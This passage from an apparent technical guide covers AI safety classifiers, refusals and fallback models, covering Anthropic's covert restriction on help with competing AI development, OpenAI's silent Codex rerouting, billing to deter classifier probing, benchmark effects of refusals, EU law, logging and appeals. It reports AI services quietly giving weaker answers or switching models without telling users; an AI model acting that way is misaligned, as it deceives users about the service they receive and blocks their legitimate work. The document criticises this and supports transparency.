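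The public 319-page system card described the policy, but nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anyone else who got a poor answer about machine learning could not have ruled out the restriction as the cause. Customers presumably also paid the full Fable price for the weakened answers, since the model had not changed.

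Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports two separate objections. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to the secrecy, calling it appalling to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, saying that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same.

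Anthropic addressed the first objection but kept the restriction. It apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the revision to 11 June. The export-control suspension began the next day, so most users could not have seen the new notice until July.

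Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against probing, whereas an invisible one can have a narrower target, so it could release one quickly with very few false positives. The argument has some force, because a narrow hidden check may interfere with fewer people than a broad visible one. But the system card had already told potential rivals that the restriction existed, so secrecy hid only its exact limits. Secrecy also prevented complaints that could have shown Anthropic whether the false-positive rate really was low.

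### What the API returns after a block

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the current developer documentation, describes a block as a successful response whose `stop_reason` is `refusal`. A second field gives one of five categories:

- `cyber`, for help with cyberattacks
- `bio`, for help with biological harm
- `frontier_llm`, for help in developing competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`, for attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning
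- `general_harms`, for other areas of the usage policy.

The third category was in the *Refusals and fallback* documentation by 16 June, while the model was still offline. If a block fits no named category, the field stays empty. The response also contains a sentence for the user, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." This sentence repeats the category in plainer words but doesn't identify which text caused the block.

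By default, the API returns only the refusal. Developers who want a fallback must request it, and can either name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one for each category. The response then identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. If a user turns it off, a refusal pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model by hand.

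Even visible fallback is not always marked in the answer. According to the launch guide by Bricken and colleagues, a streamed answer carried no marker if the switch happened before the first token, so developers had to check the usage record to detect it. The current API puts a marker at the start of such an answer, but later turns can still lack one. For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, and it adds no marker because no model refused that turn. A program that counts only markers will therefore undercount the fallback model's answers, all of which appear in the usage record.

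The switch also takes time. If the guard blocks after 100 ms and the second model has the same 600 ms time to first token, the first word appears after 700 ms. After a mid-stream block, the user sees a pause while the second model processes the conversation and the partial answer.

### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it blocked before any output, but by September 2026 it was charging for them in three categories. The table applies the current rules to the running example's 2,000-token request, at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

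| When the block comes | Category | Charge for the blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Cybersecurity, general harms or no named category | Nothing |
| Before any output | Biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction | 1.6 cents |
| After 250 tokens of output | Any | 2.6 cents |

The fallback answer costs extra, at the second model's own rates. Anthropic charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and it chose the three categories because it measures few false positives there. At 1.6 cents each, the roughly 198,000 attempts that red-teamers made against its production classifiers would have cost about $3,200. A well-funded group could easily pay that, but the charge makes automated probing less attractive than when it was free. A biologist whose legitimate question triggers a block also pays, since the policy covers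 much dual-use research. The amount is trivial, but paying for no answer is still likely to annoy them.

Long conversations would cost much more without a credit from Anthropic. The second model has no cached copy of the conversation, and storing one normally costs at least 1.25 times the basic input price, compared with 0.1 times for reading from an existing cache. The credit covers the difference, so a fully cached 100,000-token conversation costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 125,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no such credit.

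### Finding out which model answered

Companies that test AI models had trouble separating Fable 5's answers from those of Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes how several of them handled it. Claude Code recorded each switch between the models in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs and match events to tasks.

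Artificial Analysis found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus, and it published a single score combining both models' answers. Vals AI published one score with fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, these scores were 93.18 and 55.56 per cent, so Opus must have correctly answered about 38 per cent of the questions under Fable's name. The two scores on Vals AI's overall index differed only slightly, at 75.14 and 74.92, because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers.

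Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of them, sometimes switching models partway through. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable completed alone, 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0 per cent combined. If 35 per cent of tasks had switched, the combined rate would have been about 21.0 per cent, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and switched tasks differently. The tasks that triggered a classifier may also have been harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the switch.

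ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

An operator choosing a main model needs both of Vals AI's scores. The score with fallback measures what users will receive, and the score that counts refusals as failures shows how much of that depends on the second model. Both will soon be out of date if the provider retunes its classifiers, so the test results should include the date and the model that answered each question.

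### OpenAI's silent rerouting of Codex

Users of OpenAI's coding agent had run into the same problem in February 2026, with fewer clues. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability, and automated classifiers sent traffic they flagged as risky to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying user complained that the agent had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in a response dated 12 February.

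One user's log can't show how many people OpenAI rerouted, and the company expected a "very small portion" of traffic to be affected. But OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that notices were missing in most places. Only the latest test version of the command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting, and OpenAI promised the same for its other Codex apps within days. On OpenAI's forum, a reply in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes an unnamed speaker describing a similar plan, in which each notice would link to the page where users can verify their identity.

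OpenAI initially applied many of its checks to whole accounts, so an honest user flagged for one security task could also lose the better model for unrelated work. The company said it planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

By late June 2026, Codex users running GPT-5.6 could see the message "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." According to OpenAI, the answer continues if the check finds it safe, and otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

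For a harmless request, waiting is usually better than a refusal or a weaker answer. If the longer check took 4.8 seconds, like the reasoning guard in the running example, most people would accept the delay once. But OpenAI may also run the check on every request from an account with a lot of recent activity it considers risky, whatever the new requests are about. An agent that made 100 requests in a session would then lose eight minutes. OpenAI explains on a help page that seeing the message doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. The message should also include this, because many users will never open the help page. The page gives no end date for the account-level checks, because new flagged activity can extend them.

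### What European law requires

Three European laws give people a right to reasons for some automated decisions or to a human review of them, though none was written with blocked chatbot requests in mind.

Since February 2024, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has required hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks the terms of service. This covers removing or hiding a user's content and suspending the service or an account. The statement must include the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to contest the decision. Anthropic's refusal record would meet only part of these requirements, because it gives a policy area but not the facts or a way to appeal.

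Article 17 probably doesn't cover an ordinary blocked request, because it protects information that the user provided, and the service itself would have written the refused answer. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request, which might describe saving a chat history but is a poor fit for generating an answer. Article 17 is more likely to apply when a service removes a conversation that a user has published, or suspends an account because of flagged requests.

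Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

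A guard that blocks without human involvement meets the "solely automated" condition. A single refusal rarely has a significant effect, because the user can rephrase the request or use another service. The effect can be significant if the chatbot is the only practical way to apply for a benefit, or if repeated flags close an account that someone needs for work. Courts have not yet settled what counts as a significant effect for chatbots, and it is unclear who makes the decision when one company supplies the score and another sets the threshold. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself a decision because lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the supplier of a hosted guard could have duties under Article 22.

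Article 86 of the AI Act is narrower. It lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, education, credit and access to public benefits. A safety check on a general chat service isn't on that list. A check inside a recruitment chatbot might count if its block ended someone's application, though one could argue that the guard is separate from the system that assesses applicants.

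Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. That later date is the more practical one to plan for under Article 86 too, because the right it grants depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules. One could still argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those rules.

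An operator can prepare for all three laws with one notice that tells the user an automated check blocked the request, names the rule in ordinary language, identifies any model that answered instead, and links to an appeal. The notice costs almost nothing and helps users even where no law requires it.

### What to put in the log

Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. The service therefore needs to log every verdict itself, including approvals.

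| Field | Later use |
|---|---|
| Request number, time and type of check | Finding the entry when a user complains |
| Versions of the guard, policy and prompt template | Repeating the check under the same conditions |
| Score and threshold | Working out what another threshold would have blocked |
| Category | Finding the rule that causes most complaints |
| Outcome, including any fallback model or timeout | Counting refusals, weaker answers and unchecked requests |
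| Latency of the guard call and the whole request | Separating a slow guard from a slow main model |
| Appeal and its result | Correcting labels and policy text |

If an entry takes 500 bytes, two checks on each of a million requests produce 1 gigabyte a day. The text of the conversations, at about four characters per token, adds another 10 gigabytes. Both are cheap to store, but the text is risky to keep because it contains medical questions, passwords, company documents and information about people who never used the service. Staff could misuse it, thieves could steal it, and a court could order its disclosure. ARC Prize's decision not to test Fable 5 is evidence that a retention rule can also drive customers away.

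The GDPR requires operators to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. One reasonable compromise is to keep the text of blocked requests and a random sample of 1,000 allowed ones for 30 days, in a separate encrypted store. In the threshold example, that store would hold about 153,000 conversations at any time, or 0.5 per cent of the monthly total of 30 million. The sample is too small to find rare misses, so the operator still needs to send allowed requests to a second guard before deleting them.

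A log without any text can be sensitive too. An entry that links a named account to "self-harm, 0.93" may reveal something about that person's health. The log should use a random number for each account, and the key that matches numbers to names should be stored elsewhere, where fewer people have access.

A service can also keep a hash, a short code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. Anthropic remembers which conversations have fallen back by storing, for about an hour, a hash of each one and the name of the model that answered. If a user appeals and supplies the original text, the service can use the hash to confirm that the guard judged exactly those words. The hash should include a secret key, because otherwise someone who obtained the log could guess short messages and compare their hashes. This method is less helpful when the guard also read files, memory or search results,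 since the user may be unable to supply them again.

### How an appeal should work

A service should tell users whether its feedback button starts an appeal. Many of these buttons don't, and someone who believes they have appealed will wait for a reply. OpenAI tells users that a thumbs-down helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately remove checks on their account. Anthropic likewise uses reports from its apps to tune the classifiers, and has a separate appeal form for API requests.

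When a single chat message is blocked, the user can most quickly rephrase it or accept a fallback, and few people will want a ruling days later. Appeals are most useful after repeated blocks or the loss of an account. OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation's access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. It invites appeals from customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends, so a decision on the sixth day would be of little use to them. If the organisation sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can restrict only the user involved, after human review and warnings, so one person's requests need not stop everyone else's work.

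A person should decide the appeal, using the original text and the policy that applied at the time. The guard's rationale can help the reviewer find the disputed passage, but it may not give the real reason for the block. Running the same guard again is a poor check because it will usually repeat its mistake.

Reviewing appeals is manageable. If users appealed 5 per cent of the 4,090 daily blocks and each case took three minutes, reviewers would spend about ten hours a day on them between them. They should start with appeals that involve an account suspension.

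After a successful appeal, the blocked message usually remains in the conversation, so the next turn can trigger the same classifier. Anthropic warns of this when users switch back to Fable after a fallback. The service should therefore record an exception for that conversation, but not for everything the account sends in future, since one legitimate request is weak evidence that the next will be legitimate. It should also refund any charge and, with the user's permission, add the text to the examples it uses to test new versions of the guard.

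When an appeal fails, the reply should name the rule and explain how it applies to the request, without giving the score. Reviewers should also read a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed. People who know the rules well and depend on the service are the most likely to appeal, so the share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the false-block rate for everyone else.
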